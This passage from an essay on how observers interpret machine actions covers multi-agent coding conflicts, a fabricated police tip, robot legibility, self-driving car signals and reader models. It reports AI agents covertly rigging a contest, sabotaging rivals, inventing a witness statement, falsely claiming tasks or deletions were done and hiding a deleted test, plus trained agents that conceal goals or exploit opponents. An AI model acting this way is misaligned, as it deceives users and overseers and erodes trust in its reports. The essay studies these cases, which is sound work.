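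In several runs, Mythos 5 agents instead agreed to a contest that the best-performing version would win. The Rust agent reasoned privately that Rust would probably win and called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for performance measures that would favour Rust but seem neutral to the others, and reminded itself not to let them see it doing so. The other two agents accepted the result and gave up the languages their users had asked for. The contest worked because all three agents treated it as binding, but the users had no say in it.

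Anthropic suspects that conflicts end more easily when a model considers how others will react before it acts. It says that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which behaved worst, repeatedly failed to consider other agents' goals. This explanation is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways. A model can also use such foresight to tilt a settlement in its own favour, as the Rust agent did.

### Was it a misreading?

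The agents correctly recognized that the others were obstructing them, but at first mistook this for deliberate interference. It soon did become deliberate, as agents began sabotaging their rivals.

Ward and colleagues' definition of intention helps show when the obstruction becomes intentional. When the TypeScript agent first installs its version, the Rust version stops running. The agent would still have installed its version if the Rust version were guaranteed to stop anyway, so stopping Rust was not part of its reason. Suppose it then writes a program to keep shutting the Rust version down. It would have no use for that program if the Rust version were guaranteed to stay off, so it now intends the obstruction. A Rust agent that assumed malice from the start would have been wrong about the installation but right about the program, which its own retaliation may have provoked.

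Even if the agents had understood each other better, their tasks would still have clashed. As an invented example, suppose an agent gains 10 points if its own language is adopted. Locking out the others loses it 1 point and always works for whoever does it first. That leaves the agent with 9 points, compared with an average of about 3.3 if it drew lots with the other two. An agent that cares only about its task will therefore lock the others out even if it knows they are innocent.

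Suppose the agent also counts a loss of 4 for each innocent colleague it harms, and no loss for harming a hostile one. If it thinks the others are hostile, locking them out is still worth 9. If it realises they are innocent, locking them out is worth only 9 − (2 × 4) = 1, and it prefers to draw lots. Realising that the others are innocent therefore prevents the sabotage only if the agent already cares about what happens to them.

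Mythos Preview's private reasoning suggests that a model can consider force without being sure that it faces enemies. The model thought about revoking the other agents' access, and weighed the harm this could do to "real colleagues" against an endless fight that would make the system unusable. Its argument for force was about ending the damage and depended little on the others' motives.

Researchers could measure how much the misreading mattered by telling each agent at the start about the others and their instructions. If the sabotage mostly disappeared, the misreading was probably the main cause, and if it continued, the clash of tasks probably was. A hint comes from another Anthropic experiment, in which groups of 10 to 80 agents built a fantasy game together, with a shared forum and instructions to form teams. The older models often made conflicting changes to the code and abandoned many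 of them. Anthropic describes this as poor coordination and mentions no sabotage. However, those agents shared a goal, knew about each other and had somewhere to talk, so the comparison can't show which of these prevented sabotage.

The agents also needed the human help they asked for. Three agents that understand each other perfectly can stop fighting, but they can't know which language the program's owner would choose. Someone with authority over the program has to withdraw two of the three instructions.

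Agents can look hostile even when nobody has given them conflicting instructions. Anthropic asked a group of agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a turn 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. An administrator could easily have mistaken this for a denial-of-service attack, an attempt to disable a system by overloading it, though each agent was only trying to get its jobs through.

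### When outsiders take an agent at its word

Outsiders may also take an agent's statements as sincere when they are not. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a website where the public can send information to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carried them out.

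Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four types of unintended behaviour, and describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal. Anthropic named none of the organisations involved, but the police issued their own statement.

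Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes more of the company's account. The instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant.

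This message was in plain English, on a form meant for witnesses, so it was less open to interpretation than a lock on a file. Anyone who took it at face value would have believed that a person had seen something. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the police criticised the system for presenting invented information "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide".

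As far as anyone has reported, though, nobody believed the tip. It was marked as spam and never reached the centre that vets such information. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. So the tip changed no detective's mind about the murder, and in that sense the false statement did not act as a signal. A detective who followed it up would have found no witness to interview, although the reference to a missing description might have shown that the tip was false.

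The model probably wasn't trying to deceive the police, either. Its task was to perform an example task on the page, and submitting the form would have completed that task even if the police were certain to ignore it. Fortune reports that Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours it disclosed to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. That doesn't explain the tip well, because there was no restriction to work around. A simpler explanation is that the test's instructions listed harmful things to do on a website but didn't account for the people who would read what the model wrote there.

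Anthropic found the false tip on 28 September, ten weeks after the model had sent it, and waited another nine days to alert the police, who called the delay unacceptable. The company has since turned off internet access for its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### Reports of work that was not done

An agent's owner is much more likely to believe its reports than a police spam filter is to let them through. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week trial in which 20 AI researchers tried to find weaknesses in agents that had email accounts, a chat service, their own files and the ability to run commands. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. In several cases, an agent reported completing a task when the system's state showed it had not. Some reported deleting confidential information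 that was still accessible.

One agent had no tool for deleting email, so when pressed to keep something confidential, it disabled its email program altogether. It did not properly check whether the secret was gone. An owner who hears that a secret has been dealt with will probably stop worrying about it, and may learn that it still exists only when someone else reads it.

Shapira and colleagues avoid calling such reports lies. When they write that an agent "believed" it had deleted a secret, they are referring only to what it did and said. They also judge that their agents could carry out well-defined tasks but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. Such an agent may report success simply because it never checked. The researchers were looking for failures and had encouraged each other to provoke them, so the trial does not show how common false reports are in ordinary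 use.

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, estimates that about 2% of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents contained a severe misrepresentation of success. An agent can only misrepresent work that fell short, so the rate among sessions where the work fell short must be higher. If that was one session in ten, for example, the agent would have seriously misrepresented its work in one in five of them.

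In one session, an agent had to update a set of software tests. It reported that it had converted them, although it had deleted one that kept failing. It mentioned the deletion in its reasoning just before it wrote the summary, so a failure to check can't explain the omission. It may have left the deletion out so that the user would think the job was complete. Or it may have produced the kind of cheerful summary that usually ends such a session, much as Lewis and colleagues' negotiating agent had learned to say "Deal". Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by rerunning the session with a user who already knows about the deleted test. If the agent still didn't mention the deletion, it probably wasn't trying to hide it.

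Other agents may also take such reports at face value. In another experiment, Anthropic had a model make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the model that any scout might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so a careful model could eventually identify the liar from contradictions. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the Sonnet models' route choices fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

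Anthropic's models were quick to suspect agents that were only following instructions, but some were slow to suspect a source that was lying to them. This may be because the agents in the programming conflict could see the damage to their work immediately, whereas a false report does no visible harm until someone acts on it or compares it with another report.

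## How can a machine move so that people read it correctly?

An agent on a server can leave a note to explain itself, but people near a robot often have only its movements to interpret. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Predictable motion is what an observer would expect if she already knew the robot's goal. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it early in the movement.

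The movement people expect from a robot may not be the one that shows its goal soonest. Suppose a robot arm has to pick up the left of two bottles that stand close together. Someone who knows this expects the hand to go straight there. Someone who doesn't know it can't tell which bottle the robot will pick up until the hand has almost arrived. If the hand first swings out to the left, that person can tell sooner, but the movement looks odd.

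### The cost of being clear

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, set out the mathematics. They assume that observers expect robots to move efficiently. If ξ is the robot's path and C[ξ] is its cost as the observer sees it (its length, for example), then

predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ]).

The score falls exponentially as the path becomes more costly.

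For legibility, the robot needs a model of how the observer guesses its goal. If it started at S and has now reached Q, her belief that it is heading for goal G is

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−(C[S→Q] + V_G(Q) − V_G(S))).

P(G) is her belief in that goal before the robot moved, and C[S→Q] is the effort the robot has spent on the path so far. V_G(Q) is the least effort needed to reach the goal from Q, and V_G(S) is the least needed from the start. The sum after the minus sign is therefore the effort the robot has wasted if G is its goal.

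The legibility score averages her belief in the true goal, G*, over the whole movement:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

Here f(t) is a weight, such as the time remaining, that makes the early part of the movement count for more.

Suppose the observer initially thinks both bottles equally likely, and a straight start wastes nothing whichever one the robot wants. Her belief in the left bottle stays at 0.5. A swerve to the left wastes 0.2 if the robot wants the left bottle and 1.6 if it wants the right one, so

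P(left) = exp(−0.2) / (exp(−0.2) + exp(−1.6)) ≈ 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.20) ≈ 0.80.

If the robot wastes nothing more, its predictability score is exp(−0.2), or 82%, of the most efficient path's score. Suppose her belief at three successive moments is 0.5, 0.6 and 1 with the efficient path, and 0.8, 0.9 and 1 with the swerve. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the swerve raises the legibility score from 0.62 to 0.87.

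The best movement depends on the objects around the target. If the robot wants the middle one of three bottles, going straight is also the most legible choice, because a swerve either way would suggest a different bottle. To make the goal clear, the planner may send the hand closer to an obstacle than people expect.

### What people made of the movements

The researchers recruited 432 people online and showed them videos in which a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reached towards one of two objects. Some participants drew the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

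People rated the predictable paths as closer to what they had expected than the legible paths, by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. The legible paths scored higher on a measure that rewarded quick, correct guesses, averaging 6.75 against 5.73 for the predictable paths. Random guessing would score about 2.5. Both differences were statistically significant but small, and the choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation in each measure.

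HERB was an exception, because people did not find its direct reach more predictable than its curved one. The researchers asked five more people what they would expect HERB to do, and got five different answers. One expected it to reach around the other object to avoid knocking it over with its large hand. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would push against the other object for support. The formulas depend on what the observer considers efficient, and people evidently disagree about that when a robot is unfamiliar.

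Watching a video is also easier than working beside a machine. In her thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) tested such motion in a physical task that people and a robot did together. The results suggested that the motion improved performance as well as people's trust and comfort.

### When a stop looks like an offer

According to *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025), pedestrians first judge a driver's intentions from the car's speed, its distance and the gaps in traffic. They then look for eye contact or a wave to confirm their guess, especially if the situation is ambiguous. A driverless car can't give them that confirmation unless its designers add a substitute for the driver's signals.

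In 2023, Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen published a study of 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos of self-driving cars. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one scene of a family of four trying to cross a residential street. A car slowed, and the parents waved it on. Instead, it stopped beside them for 11 seconds. When the family began to cross, the car started moving again and they jumped back onto the pavement. The person in the back seat rolled down the window and yelled, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

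The family reasonably concluded that the car was giving way. By Dragan and Srinivasa's formula, the stop was strong evidence of this, because standing still for 11 seconds is inefficient for a car that is driving on but not for one that is giving way. But the formula assumes that the car is moving efficiently towards one of the goals the observer has in mind. Brown's explanation is that the car stopped to avoid hitting the family and did not understand their signals. If so, the family mistook a safety stop for an offer to let them cross.

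Other road users often can't tell why a self-driving car has stopped or whether it is yielding (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, *Walking with Robots*, 2026). Researchers had earlier called this the halting problem. Sometimes the car seems to be waiting for another car, then sets off just as that car does, and both get stuck. The evidence shows in detail how such misunderstandings unfold, but not how common they are, because it comes from videos that enthusiasts chose to film and upload.

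Self-driving cars newer than those in the videos still have this problem. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown describes cars that take a very long time to decide whether to go at four-way junctions. Hannah Pelikan, who has filmed self-driving shuttle buses, adds that stopping to show uncertainty can create new problems. Brown and colleagues saw similar confusion in six hours of video of airport cleaning robots, where a robot's sudden stop could make passengers stop too, unsure whether to walk on or wait for it to pass.

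Some robotaxis now hesitate less. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars, once known for extreme caution, had begun to drive more assertively in San Francisco. A driver behind two of them in a tunnel saw both change lanes at the same time, and compared one to an aggressive New York taxi driver. Quicker decisions should mean fewer stand-offs at junctions, but they can also make a car seem aggressive.

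A stopped car can also block traffic, whether or not people understand why it stopped. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) lists incidents in which robotaxis stopped in traffic lanes and blocked buses and streetcars, and one in which cars that had paused for bad weather obstructed the road. The paper recommends that cars pull over somewhere safe. That would probably reduce misreadings too, since a car parked at the kerb doesn't look as if it is waiting for someone to cross.

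### Braking that pedestrians can see

A car's intentions can be unclear even when it drives smoothly. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) examined 23 cases in which pedestrians hesitated as a car turned left, nine of them involving automated cars. In several of these, the pedestrian began to slow down as the automated car entered the junction and kept slowing even though the car made no sudden move. The researchers suggest that the car seemed unwilling to yield because it did not visibly slow down. This is a plausible reading of a few recordings, but nobody asked the pedestrians what they thought.

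*Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (2025) proposes that a car should brake more noticeably when comfortable braking would leave a pedestrian unsure. A useful measure is how long the car would take to arrive if it kept its current speed. If the car doesn't brake, that time falls by one second every second, and the pedestrian sees no sign that it will yield.

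For example, a car 30 metres from a pedestrian and travelling at 10 metres per second would arrive in three seconds. If it brakes just hard enough to stop at the pedestrian's feet, at about 1.7 metres per second squared, the time to arrival, calculated from its current speed, falls half as fast as it would without braking. At 2.5 metres per second squared, that time initially falls a quarter as fast as it would without braking, and the car stops 10 metres short. The harder braking is less comfortable for passengers but easier for the pedestrian to notice.

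In the paper's model, the extra braking matters most when the gap is fairly small and the pedestrian might or might not cross. With a larger gap, pedestrians are more willing to cross even without it. If the car would do better to drive through and the pedestrian is unlikely to step out, the car gives no sign of yielding.

### Lights and displays

Designers can also have the car signal what it will do. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty on Display*, tested this in virtual reality with 26 people aged 18 to 34, who had to cross a street at night as a driverless car approached. In every condition, the car stopped and projected a green zebra crossing onto the road. In some, it also braked steadily and displayed "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence of 90% or 20%. In others, it slowed down, sped up again and then stopped, with sharper changes in speed signalling lower confidence.

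People found the display easier to notice and more intuitive, and they preferred it. The movements left them unsure what the car was signalling, particularly when its confidence was low. However, the comparison put movement at a disadvantage, because a car that speeds up again after slowing down normally looks as if it isn't going to stop. Steady, early braking might have worked much better.

The car also yielded every time, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when the display is wrong. Luo and colleagues note earlier findings that simple messages on a car can make pedestrians trust it too much, especially if the car or its display makes a mistake. A car can switch on a light whatever it does next, but braking is harder to fake because it slows the car. The family in the video would have been in more danger if the car had displayed a green crossing before it moved off.

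### Giving the observer a place in the score

Reaching arms and braking cars have fairly obvious goals, but an agent may instead have a preferred way of doing things. Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, extend legibility to this case, drawing on experiments from two of their earlier papers. Their agent has a model of its own decisions and a second model, with the same structure, of what an observer thinks is behind them. It scores each action a as

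Q_leg(a) = Q(a) + α log P(π | a)

where Q(a) is the reward it expects for the task, π is the policy it is really following and P(π | a) is the probability the observer gives that policy after seeing the action. The number α sets how much being understood matters.

In the bottle example, the swerve has a penalty of 0.2 and raises the observer's belief from 0.5 to 0.80, which increases the belief's logarithm by about 0.47. The robot will therefore swerve if α is more than about 0.4.

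Persiani and Hellström tested the method on a simulated agent that walked through tunnels with patches of different colours. Each policy favoured one colour, so a legible agent should avoid the other colours.

| α | Legibility | Tunnels completed without hitting an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 96% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 87% |

Raising α from 0 to 1 increased legibility by 0.18 and lowered the success rate by four percentage points. Raising it from 1 to 5 added only 0.03 to legibility and lowered the success rate by another eight points. But the legibility figures come from the agent's own model of an observer. In the user study that Persiani and Hellström describe, a robot explained its plan in words rather than showing it through movement. People guessed its goal sooner when it chose the most informative steps to mention than when it went through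 the plan in order, forwards or backwards.

The method's weak point is its assumption that the observer's model has the same structure as the agent's. A car that often stops because it is unsure would assume that pedestrians consider uncertainty as a possible reason, but the family at the kerb apparently did not. Persiani and Hellström reply that the two models can always be combined into a larger one that both sides share. This is mathematically true, but someone, or the car itself, still has to learn how people interpret its behaviour.

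### When exaggeration backfires

A swerve can show a person which goal the robot is heading for, even if she doesn't know that the swerve is for her benefit. In Dragan and Srinivasa's formula, the observer only compares how much effort the robot would have wasted so far if it were pursuing each goal. Like the photograph in Grice's example, the swerve is evidence even if nobody takes it as a message.

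The more a machine exaggerates a movement, the more it relies on the person watching to realise that the movement is meant for her. Someone teaching a child to tie a shoelace makes slow, oversized loops, which would look strange to a person who didn't know it was a lesson. People can recognise a movement as communicative because it wastes effort in a way that would help someone watching. But a faulty machine also wastes effort, and a passer-by has little reason to think the machine is communicating rather than malfunctioning.

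The formula leaves out this possibility. With two goals, more extreme swerves can keep scoring as more legible, because each one makes the other goal less likely. Suppose the observer also considers that the robot may be doing something else entirely, perhaps because it is broken. A broken robot might move anywhere, so this explanation keeps the same weight however odd the movement. Say each bottle starts with a weight of 1, and this explanation has a weight of 0.01 for a partner who is clearing the table with the robot and 0.3 for a passer-by. The table gives each observer's belief that the robot wants the left bottle.

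| Movement | Effort wasted if left / right | Original formula | Partner | Passer-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight start | 0 / 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Swerve | 0.2 / 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Extreme swerve | 3 / 6 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.14 |

The moderate swerve helps both the partner and the passer-by. The extreme swerve gives the partner almost no more information than the moderate one, and it leaves the passer-by 85% sure that the robot is doing something else.

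Dragan and Srinivasa found signs that too much exaggeration makes a path harder for people to read. They capped how inefficient a dot's path could be, a limit they call a trust region, and tested seven versions with about 300 participants. People guessed the dot's goal faster and more accurately as the cap rose to 40, but higher caps brought no further improvement. Scores did not fall significantly even at 320, but many people had either guessed at once or waited until the dot reached its goal. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore asked 90 more people to guess halfway through. Those who saw the most exaggerated path were less confident than those who saw the path capped at 40, and were more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither goal.

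These participants knew they were supposed to guess a goal and could see the two candidates. A stranger in the street doesn't know that she should be guessing or what the options are, so the safe amount of exaggeration is probably smaller for her. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest setting the limit to suit the person watching or the ambiguity of the scene. A robot that works with the same colleague every day could gradually find her limit. A car meets mostly strangers, so it would do better to exaggerate something they already understand, such as braking early, than to invent a new movement.

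## How can an agent learn to predict what its actions will say?

Dragan and Srinivasa's robots could plan clear movements because the researchers had written a formula for what people would infer from each movement. Nobody has such a formula for what an office worker will conclude from a locked file, so an agent in an office has to learn from the people and programs that see its work. It needs a reader model, its own estimate of what observers will infer from each action it could take.

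Hanabi agents had an easier task because every player used the same formula and could calculate a public belief. Training an agent to stay close to human play, as Meta did with Diplodocus, makes its actions more familiar, but the agent doesn't learn from this how someone will interpret an unfamiliar one.

### Training and using a reader model

A developer would start by collecting people's responses to the agent's actions. The file-converting agent could lock the file for some randomly chosen colleagues and convert a copy for the others. The developer could ask half of each group what they think the agent is trying to do, and just record how the other half react. Questions can plant suspicions and reactions can have other causes, so neither kind of data is fully reliable, but the developer can check one against the other.

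The reader model takes an action, plus whatever the agent knows about the situation and the observer, and predicts the observer's belief. Training adjusts the model until its predictions closely match the beliefs people reported. It has to be trained on what observers concluded, not on the truth about the agent. In the file example, a model trained on the truth would predict a belief of 0.1 after a lock, while the colleague's belief is 0.4.

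The agent can then score each action a as

score(a) = u(a) − Σᵢ wᵢ × Lᵢ(bᵢ(a))

where u(a) is the task payoff, wᵢ is the probability that observer i sees the action, bᵢ(a) is the belief that the reader model predicts for that observer, and Lᵢ is what the belief would cost the agent. The sum is the penalty term.

Locking the file (action A) is worth 10 − 8p, where p is the probability that the colleague retaliates, and converting a copy (action B) is worth 9. The agent should therefore lock the file only if it is at least 87.5% sure that she won't retaliate.

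A modest error in the reader model can therefore be expensive. Suppose it predicts that A will put the colleague's belief in hostility at 0.2 instead of 0.4. She retaliates above 0.3, so the agent expects 10 and receives 2. It could make this mistake even if it understood exactly how she reasons about locks, just by assuming that she started with a suspicion of 4% instead of 10%:

(0.04 × 0.6) / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 0.024 / 0.12 = 0.2.

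People have had different experiences with software agents, so wrong priors of this kind are probably common. It would help if the reader model also estimated its own uncertainty. If it predicted 0.2 but assigned a 20% chance to her belief going above 0.3, A would be worth 8.4 and the agent would convert a copy.

When the reader model wrongly predicts that a harmless action will look alarming, the agent avoids the action and never learns that it was harmless. The opposite error is easier to correct, because the agent takes the action, suffers the loss and has new data to learn from.

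An agent that picks the best-scoring action from hundreds will tend to choose one whose penalty the reader model has underestimated. The developer should collect reactions to the actions that the trained agent prefers, then retrain the reader model on them. Training also needs varied observers. The final test should use new ones, including AI models from other companies, because the reader model could do well with familiar colleagues just by memorizing each person's habits.

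More than one person may be watching. Suppose a second colleague thinks locks are good practice, so her belief in hostility after a lock is 0.05. An agent that averaged the two beliefs would get 0.225. Since that is below 0.3, it would expect no retaliation, although the first colleague is certain to retaliate. The formula avoids this mistake by calculating the loss from each observer separately and then adding the losses.

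It can't make every audience happy, though. If the second colleague instead thinks private copies are theft, A is worth 2 because of the first colleague and B is worth 1 because of the second. The agent would do better to wait until both have gone home, even if the delay cut its payoff to 6.

### Revealing a goal without a model of the observer

An agent can make its goal clearer without predicting anyone's reaction. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained an agent called Alice to maximise

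E[r] + β × I(A; G | S)

where r is the task reward and I(A; G | S) is the mutual information between her action and her goal, given her current state. The information is high if she would act differently with a different goal. A positive β rewards Alice for revealing her goal, and a negative β rewards her for hiding it. A second version uses the information in her states instead, for observers who can see where she is but not what she does.

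In one test, Alice had to reach the top left or top right corner of a small grid. With a positive β, she moved sideways at once. With a negative β, she went straight up for as long as she could without lengthening her route, then turned. The researchers also trained a second agent, Bob, to find the same corner by watching her. He took about 30% longer when she had learned to hide her goal.

Alice also sometimes took a longer route to hide her goal. In another game, she could pick up a key to the right door or go further for a master key to both doors. With a negative β, she fetched the master key about half the time. Bob had a shorter path to the doors and usually matched or beat her there, but against this version of Alice he did so in well under half of the games.

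The method is useful where practising with real observers would be expensive or dangerous. But Alice has to know in advance whether Bob is a friend or a rival. If a friend and a rival are both watching, she can't use a single β to reveal her goal to one and hide it from the other.

Bob had also learned from watching Alice, so he knew her habits. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that a less capable observer might not be able to decode everything her actions reveal. A worse problem for unintended signals is that the lock alarms the colleague even though it carries no information about hostility, and the agent could not learn this from the objective.

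### Beliefs about beliefs

To predict the observer's alarm, the agent needs a belief about what she believes. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) calls this second-order theory of mind and argues that legible planning requires it. Persiani and Hellström point out that an agent with such a belief can either act in a way that fits her model of it or give her an explanation.

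*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* presents interactive POMDPs, a planning method that can nest such beliefs to any depth. A POMDP is a planning problem in which the agent can't observe the full state of the world and has to work with probabilities. The interactive version adds possible models of the other agent to the unknowns. A level 0 agent treats everyone else as noise, a level 1 agent has beliefs about level 0 agents, and a level 2 agent has beliefs about level 1 agents. If the colleague reasons about the file-converting agent at level 1, the agent has to reason at level 2 to predict what she will conclude.

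If the planner considers M models at each level, planning at level l requires solving on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models, that is roughly 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3. Even a single POMDP is PSPACE-hard when the agent plans a limited number of steps ahead, so computer scientists don't expect to find a fast method that works in all cases. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, which means no algorithm can solve every case.

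Deeper reasoning doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, because an agent can still fail to predict someone who reasons more deeply than it does. Two agents also can't model each other completely, since each model would have to contain the other.

Researchers have found approximations that need less computation. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) uses random samples. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) reduces planning time to a polynomial by predicting the other agent's intention with a simpler model, in which that agent can fully observe its environment. This works well when the other agent does have good sensors. It would work less well in the file example, where the colleague misreads the lock partly because she can't see why the agent needs it.

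Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, used an interactive POMDP to track beliefs but not to plan, which avoided the part that takes the most computation. They asked people to teach a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins. The teacher placed one card at a time, and the learner replied with a comment about what it knew.

The learner also estimated what the teacher thought the learner knew. It considered several models of the teacher, with different degrees of two common biases, and gave more weight to those that predicted the cards the teacher chose. When it detected that the teacher had a mistaken belief, it told the teacher what they seemed to be teaching and which other possibility it had not yet ruled out.

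In the analysed data from 30 people, teachers chose more informative cards after this learner's comments than after those of two simpler learners. They also rated its feedback more useful, at 3.62 compared with 3.14 for each of the others. The simpler learners could also make two comments at a time, so the improvement didn't come just from saying more.

Teachers did not become more confident about what the learner knew, and sessions were not significantly shorter. Many teachers couldn't tell the learners apart. The researchers also wrote the teacher models by hand, and the learner corrected people in words rather than through its actions. The study is still some of the best evidence that modelling a person's mistaken belief about a machine can change what that person does. Keeping several models of the observer is also a sensible way to guard against a wrong prior, as long as one of them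 is roughly right.

### Learning from the receiver's policy

If the observer is another program, training can make use of that program's policy. Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a sender that knows more than a receiver and tries to influence it through messages. Ordinary reinforcement learning would treat a message like any other action. The researchers' "signaling gradient" also takes into account how a small change in the sender's messages would change what the receiver does. It adjusts the sender in proportion to the average of

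W(s, a) × [∇ log π(a | o, σ) + ∇ log φ(σ | s, o)].

Here s is the state of the world, σ is the message, o is what the receiver can see for itself and a is the receiver's action. The sender chooses messages by the rule φ and the receiver chooses actions by the rule π. W is the payoff the sender expects after the action, and ∇ is the effect of small changes in the sender's rule. Ordinary learning leaves out the first term in the brackets, which contains the receiver's response.

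In one test, a professor writes references for students, a third of whom are strong. An employer gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 1 from hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 from every hire. If the professor recommends everyone, the letters are useless and the employer hires nobody. If the professor honestly recommends only the strong students, the employer hires a third of the class. The professor does best by recommending all the strong students and just under half of the weak ones. A recommended student is then slightly more likely to be strong than weak, so the employer hires nearly two thirds of the class.

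The professor learned its best strategy only when the researchers added a constraint that following its letters should benefit the employer. Without the constraint, the employer ended up ignoring the letters, whether or not the professor used the signaling gradient. The gradient mattered more in a second game, in which the receiver took many steps across a grid.

The messages in these games affected payoffs only through the receiver's response. A lock also directly keeps the colleague out of the file, so the method would need to be extended to cover it. The sender also needs access to the receiver's policy during training, which is possible with a simulated colleague but not with a real one.

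Lin and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt their expectation that a trained sender will be able to persuade any rational receiver it meets later. The professor sent a 1 for a strong student in some training runs and a 0 in others. Each employer understood the professor it had trained with, but an employer from another run could have read the opposite meaning into the letters, much as Hanabi agents misread each other's hints.

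Choosing messages is even harder when the receiver thinks ahead. The employer could refuse to hire anyone, even when the letters were useful, to force the professor to be more honest in future. In general, finding the best messages for such a receiver is NP-hard, so no fast method is known.

### Observers who learn

A reader model predicts what an observer will believe after an action. Opponent shaping instead tries to influence what another agent will learn to do. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method called LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the settings that determine two agents' policies, and V₁ for the first agent's expected return. An ordinary learner tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if the other agent would stay the same. A LOLA agent tries to increase

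V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the change it expects in the other agent's settings when that agent next learns. Since Δθ₂ depends on how the first agent behaves, the first agent can learn to behave in ways that teach the other to treat it better.

The researchers tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better in any single round by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Ordinary learners betrayed each other. Two LOLA agents learned to cooperate by playing tit for tat, in which a player copies the other's last move.

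LOLA assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA agents as "arrogant", because they assume they can shape their opponents without having to adapt to being shaped themselves. LOLA also requires knowledge of the other agent's learning rule. Later methods don't, because they learn from experience how opponents change.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted these later methods to language models, using two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. One copy, the opponent, updated its policy after every 20-round game, while the other, the shaper, updated only after five games, so it could learn from how the opponent had changed.

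In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners each earned 1 per round. When a shaper played, it earned 3.96 and its opponent earned 0.10. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it further. In a stag hunt, where both players do best by taking a risk together, shaping raised the average reward of both from 1.30 to 3.96.

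The shapers also succeeded against opponents that differed in how cooperative they were at the start. But Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a new shaper for each kind of opponent, so the experiment doesn't show that a shaper could influence an opponent it hadn't trained against. The agents had only two moves to choose from and couldn't talk to each other.

Agents can change what an action means without trying to influence anyone. The colleague in the file example was wrong because she thought benign agents locked the file 10% of the time, when the true figure was 60%. Suppose benign agents acquire good reader models, learn that locks alarm people and cut their rate to 10%, while hostile agents don't change theirs. An agent that locks the file now has a 0.4 probability of being hostile, which is what the colleague had wrongly believed. Her belief has become correct because agents adapted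 to it, and a benign agent that still has to lock the file will find it harder to explain why. If hostile agents then cut their rate to 10% too, the probability falls back to 0.1. A reader model trained on last year's reactions could therefore be wrong even if it was accurate at the time.

### Language models that know but do not act

The text that language models learn from includes a great deal about how people interpret each other, so the models may be able to predict a colleague's reaction without special training. But they may not use those predictions when they act. Researchers call the ability to answer questions about other people's beliefs literal theory of mind, and the ability to act well in light of those beliefs functional theory of mind. According to *Position* (2024), neither directly implies the other.

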